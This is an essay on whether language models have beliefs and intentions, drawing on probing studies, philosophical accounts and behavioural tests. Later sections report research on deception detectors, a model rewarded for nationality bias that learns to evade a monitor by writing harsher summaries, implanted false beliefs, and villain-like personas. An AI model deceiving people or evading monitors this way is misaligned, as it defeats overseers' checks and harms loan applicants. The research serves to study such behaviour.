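Programmers often take the intentional stance towards language models without thinking about it. A programmer might say that Gemini, Google's model, is getting confused because it thinks he uses one software tool when he uses another. He names the right tool in his next request, expecting a better answer, and often gets one. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give an example like this in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Following Dennett, they count a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief predicts what the system does. But they think beliefs can be much harder to attribute to a language model than to a person or an animal.

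A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. Its developers first train it to predict human-written text, then to give answers that people rate highly. To produce a reply, a chatbot such as ChatGPT picks a likely word, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Since no programmer has labelled the model's beliefs or intentions, researchers have to look for them in its behaviour or in its activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes text.

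### A board inside the network

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think there is strong evidence that models represent the world, but that the question about dispositions is still open.

One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a small network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or described the board, but it learned to produce mostly legal moves. Othello has too many possible positions for the network to have memorised them all. Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a separate program whose only input was the network's activations, to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time.

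A probe can find information in a network's activations that the network never uses. Changing the activations can test whether the information affects what the network does. When Li and colleagues altered Othello-GPT's activations to match a different board position, it tended to choose moves that were legal in that position.

Othello-GPT is a good reply to some critics who say that a system trained only to predict the next word does not need to represent anything else. Keeping track of the board is an effective way to predict Othello moves. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy conditions from several theories of representation, including Fodor's requirement that representations help cause behaviour.

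But a model can represent a board without wanting to win. Othello-GPT learned to continue lists of moves, so an observer who expected it to find the strongest move would probably predict it badly. Goldstein and Levinstein say the crucial question about chatbots is whether their outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find language models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

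### Four standards for a belief-like state

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed standards for deciding whether an internal state is enough like a belief to count as one. Suppose a probe reads a network's activations and gives each sentence a number from 0 to 1, and we want to treat that number as the network's credence in the sentence.

The first standard is accuracy, which means the probe's number should usually be high for truths and low for falsehoods, at least on subjects the network could have learned about. Accuracy isn't enough, because the probe might be detecting something that usually goes with truth, such as whether a sentence sounds like a textbook.

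The numbers should also be coherent. If the probe gives 0.8 to "The Nile is in Africa" and 0.7 to "The Nile is not in Africa", the two numbers add up to 1.5 rather than 1, so they can't be probabilities. This is a practical problem, since Levinstein and Herrmann found in an earlier study that probes that did well on ordinary statements could fail when the statements contained "not".

Uniformity requires that one method of reading the activations work across subjects. If researchers needed one probe for geography and another for medicine, they might have found two unrelated features, neither of which represented truth in general. Finally, the network must use the state to produce its answers, as Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board.

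The coherence standard comes from the formal view of belief. A decision theorist can assign Nora a credence in rain without supposing that anything in her head corresponds to it, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for something in the network that corresponds to a credence. This search is more practical in a network than in Nora's head because researchers can record and change any of the network's activations. If they found a state that met all four standards, both Fodor and a decision theorist would have reason to call it belief-like. Even if they found none, a decision theorist could still use credences to describe the network's answers.

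### Belief, quasi-belief and degrees of belief

We can also discuss what a model will do without deciding whether it really believes anything. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, says that a system has a *quasi-belief* that p if we can interpret its behaviour as believing that p under an appropriate scheme. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new term. If a model quasi-believes that one solution would be the most helpful and quasi-desires to be as helpful as it can, we can expect it to give that solution, whether or not it also has real beliefs.

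Chalmers admits that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat, for example, quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its user, although it seems unlike a modern language model. Chalmers can reply that we need many more quasi-beliefs to predict what a modern model will do, and that they help us predict it in many more situations.

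In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita argues that interpretationism attributes too much to language models. Words like "believes" and "wants" come from the study of creatures with brains, and he argues that using them suggests that a language model has the same kinds of states. He also objects to adding "quasi-" to these words, because he thinks the resulting explanations are hollow and could miss whatever states a model does have.

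DeVita would replace words like "knowledge," "belief" and "desire" with what he calls cognitive graphs. The graph for something like knowledge has an arrow from a query to a store of information and another from the store to an output. For something like belief, he adds a number from 0 to 1 to the output to show how certain the system is. For something like desire, the system ranks its possible outputs by how well they serve a goal and returns the best one. These graphs avoid psychological words, but the one for knowledge would also fit a search engine. To predict what a model will say about the Nile, we also have to specify what its store contains about the Nile, which is much the same as saying that it believes the Nile is in Africa.

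*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives a reason to keep some of the old distinctions. Suppose researchers find that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system. The system could be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Even if they knew which, they would still have to find out whether it was a goal, a prediction or a supposition. We need these distinctions to know what the system is likely to do, whatever we call the states.

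The AI researcher Murray Shanahan is more cautious. In *Talking about Large Language Models*, he warns against saying that a bare model "knows" or "believes" things. If someone asks who first walked on the Moon and the model answers "Neil Armstrong", it has predicted which words are likely to come next and can't check them against the world. The warning applies less to a system that can search the web or run a program and change its answer when it finds a mistake. Shanahan (2024) expects people to find it increasingly hard to resist ascribing human qualities to chatbots, especially chatbots with virtual bodies.

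Shanahan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that we treat a chatbot as playing a character. We could then predict the chatbot's behavior from the character's beliefs without supposing that the chatbot has them. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, replies that when an actor plays an angry man, we can predict the character because the actor understands anger and intends to portray it. If a language model has no beliefs or intentions, we need another explanation of why its character behaves so sensibly. The model might just be combining patterns from human writing. Shevlin thinks this is a plausible account of early models, which changed character unpredictably, but less plausible for chatbots that keep a steady character while taking in new information and working with other systems.

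Shevlin suggests asking how belief-like a state is in several respects, such as whether it responds to evidence, combines with other states in reasoning, and has emotional effects. People's own beliefs vary in these ways. Someone with Capgras delusion may insist that an impostor has replaced his wife but show little interest in who did it or why. What a chatbot learns during a conversation often disappears when the conversation ends, and it probably isn't upset to find that it was wrong. But it can combine information about almost any subject, whereas a chess computer's "beliefs" concern only chess. Shevlin's approach is useful for identifying such differences, but it doesn't provide a way to weigh them.

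### Which thing has the belief?

Suppose Nora tells a chatbot that a meeting has moved to Thursday, and Vera tells the same chatbot in a separate conversation that the meeting has moved to Friday. The chatbot will help Nora prepare for Thursday and Vera for Friday. A single believer behind both conversations would have contradictory beliefs, whereas a separate believer in each conversation would be consistent.

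Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare several candidates for what the believer is.

| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network in general | It behaves too differently in different conversations |
| Physical instance | A particular machine running the model | A conversation can move between machines, and one machine can handle many conversations |
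| Virtual instance | The model running one conversation, on whatever machines | If the conversation switches to another model, it has a second believer |
| Thread | All the instances that take over the same conversation in turn | The believer may be spread over several different models |

Chalmers prefers the thread. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, a forum post about his view, compares the chatbot to an online shopping cart. The cart may run on many machines around the world, but it is still a real thing that customers can rely on.

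Jonathan Birch objects that little more than the written transcript connects one step of a conversation with the next, which is too weak a connection for a lasting mind. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the network also stores the results of earlier processing and uses them for each new word. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, there are $8 \times 80 \times 100 = 64{,}000$ such links to the first hundred words or parts of words, each carrying 128 numbers. Birch could reply that the same model could recalculate all of these from the transcript. But a different model would process the transcript differently and so couldn't recalculate them, which is why Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

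They also take seriously the idea that the believer is a persona, a character that the model adopts. When researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models began to behave like a fairly consistent villain in unrelated conversations. We could identify the believer with the persona in one conversation, or with the same persona wherever the model adopts it.

Congdon points out that telling a model to play a villain can reverse its quasi-beliefs at once, and concludes that the idea of a quasi-belief is of limited use. Someone who identifies the believer with the persona can reply that no belief has changed, because a different believer has taken over. But if we count a new believer whenever the answers change, beliefs will be stable however erratic the model is. The persona view helps with prediction only if we can say in advance what will change the persona.

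### Sixteen questions about one patient

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single degree of belief can predict a model's answers to different questions about the same case. The cases were patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players in the game Werewolf who might be the werewolf, and social science experiments that might come out either way. They used 500 cases of each kind and asked every model 16 questions about each case.

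Some questions required a probability estimate, and others required a decision. For example, a model could be told to recommend a test if the chance of disease was above one third, told that missing the disease was twice as bad as testing a healthy patient, or offered a bet on the disease at odds of 2 to 1. An agent that maximises expected utility would give the same answer to all three.

Smolin and Wilder supposed that the model has one degree of belief, $z$, about each case. For the decisions with a stated threshold $\tau$, one version of their model is

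$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{yes}) = \alpha + \beta\,\big[\text{logit}(z) - \text{logit}(\tau)\big]$$

where $\text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. The number $\alpha$ is a general leaning towards yes or no, and $\beta$ is how sharply the answers depend on whether $z$ is above the threshold. With a threshold of one third and no general leaning, two imaginary language models would answer as follows.

| Degree of belief | Chance of "yes" if β = 3 | Chance of "yes" if β = 0.5 |
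|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 39% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 59% |
| 0.7 | 99% | 68% |

We can predict a lot about what the model will do from its degree of belief if $\beta$ is 3, but much less if $\beta$ is 0.5.

Smolin and Wilder estimated $z$ from a model's answers to some of the questions and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and explained about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Allowing each model two hidden numbers per case instead of one made no detectable difference.

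This is good evidence that the most capable models are coherent in the sense Dennett and the decision theorists mean. It doesn't show that the models have an inner state corresponding to $z$, because a simple risk calculator that applied the right thresholds would also pass. The estimates also rely on the probabilities the models state. Smolin and Wilder use these to fix the scale of $z$, because a model that acted on half the probability it stated could look just as orderly.

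They also let a model start reasoning about a case, split the conversation into separate continuations, and compared the beliefs they inferred from each. The models' beliefs changed meaningfully as they reasoned, so it is sometimes more useful to attribute a belief to one conversation than to the model in general.

Unlike these questions, the tests by Slocum and colleagues (2025) included arguing with the model. The researchers trained models on invented documents that presented false claims as facts. They then asked questions that depended indirectly on the claims, told the models to examine their answers critically, and challenged the claims directly. Many of the implanted claims survived, but those that contradicted basic knowledge about the world were fragile. Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers can't assume a model believes something just because they trained it to.

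### Telling Gemini that it is Qwen

Smith and colleagues asked whether researchers could test a deception detector, a program that warns people when a model is trying to mislead them. This requires examples in which researchers are sure that a model is saying something it doesn't believe. They usually find out what the model believes in one conversation and call it deceptive if it says the opposite in another, which works only if the belief stays the same.

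In one case study, Smith and colleagues gave Gemini a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the conversation) saying that it was Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. When a user asked, Gemini said that it was Qwen. Gemini normally says that it comes from Google, so this looks like an ideal example of a lie, but the researchers found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. Convincing evidence that it couldn't be Qwen sometimes worked.

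They compared this with prompts from MASK, a test of honesty that puts models in invented situations. When they told the model it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it almost always said it was Gemini. The effect was also different when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, or to be an obviously fictional character. The four models they asked also rated the Qwen prompts as much more plausible than the MASK ones. Smith and colleagues concluded that the original prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, so it wasn't lying.

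They considered whether Gemini was just obeying its instructions, but thought the "pretend" version counted against this. The comparison isn't conclusive, because an obedient system might treat the two prompts differently without believing either. Someone told to pretend knows what "stop role-playing" means, but someone told only "You are Qwen" may not think it applies to them. A better test would give Gemini a task that it would do differently if it were Qwen, without asking who it was.

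Role-play makes other cases hard to classify too. One MASK prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, where only the agent knows about a recent incident. The President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but wrote its answer like a scene from a novel, describing how it snapped to attention and hid its nerves. MASK would count this as dishonest. But a novelist who writes a lie for a character isn't trying to deceive the reader, and Gemini may have been doing something similar. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would probably write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

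These examples raise the same problem as the neighbour's umbrella, but in a more serious form. We can usually assume that an animal wants food and safety, and so work out what it believes from what it does, but we are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals. In an ordinary conversation, the model also only produces text, so we can't see it act against what it says. Smith and colleagues expect to learn more from models that write and run software, because these models can take actions that contradict their words.

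### Trained reflexes and intentions

A model may also seem to have a strategy when it has only learned a reflex. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, a reflex is more likely.

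In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications. They rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have been planning to get round the monitor, or it may just have learned to write harsher summaries for some nationalities. To find out, we could tell the model that the monitor was switched off. If it then mentioned nationality openly, that would be some evidence of a plan, although adding this statement to the prompt might affect its answers in other ways, as in Ward and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.

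Williams (2025) has argued from evidence about internal representations that language models can form something like intentions. That same year, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported a good example for applying Bratman's account. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the line, its activations represented "rabbit", the word it then used to end the line. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model ended the line with "habit" instead, and when they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a different line that led up to that word.

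The representation did two of the things Bratman expects of an intention. It settled which word would end the line before the model reached that point, and it guided the choice of the words leading up to it. The model also seemed to fill in a partial plan, since it had the last word before it had the rest of the line.

We learn much less about commitment from the couplet. Bratman's planners rule out options that conflict with their plans and don't reconsider those plans every time a slightly better option appears. A single line of verse gives a model little chance to do either. We could test for both in a longer task by offering the model a slightly better option halfway through, or by asking for something that conflicts with a step it hasn't reached yet, as with the delivery robot's parcel.

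Models that carry out long tasks often write themselves a list of steps. The list might serve some of the functions of an intention, since the model can reread it and carry on where it left off. But a list, like a recipe, isn't yet a plan, and the model can ignore it. To count it as a plan, we would have to see whether the model uses it to choose its next step and to turn down requests that conflict with it.

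### Predicting models in unfamiliar situations

Critics of the term "quasi-belief" have objected in online discussions that even if attributing beliefs to a model has worked well for months, this doesn't tell us what the model will do in a new kind of situation. A model can resemble a person in familiar cases and then behave in ways no person would, and calling its states "beliefs" may make us expect the resemblance to continue. Chalmers thinks current models are consistent enough to have a large core of quasi-beliefs, even if they are too inconsistent on some subjects to have any. The critics doubt we can rely on that core outside the cases we have checked.

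Smolin and Wilder provide some evidence on this. They fitted their equation to two of the three kinds of case and used it to predict answers about the third. They also left out one way of presenting the decision, such as bets, and predicted the answers to it from the others. The predictions still explained roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation for the most capable models, but became much less accurate for weaker ones.

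So for capable models, beliefs inferred in one setting can tell us something about another, and the objection is too strong if it denies this. But every setting in this experiment involved a yes-or-no question, a clear description of the case, and no one trying to persuade the model to change its answer. Gemini's answers about itself depended on whether a prompt told it to *be* Qwen or to *pretend* to be Qwen, and an observer who had only seen it identify itself correctly would have had little reason to expect that.
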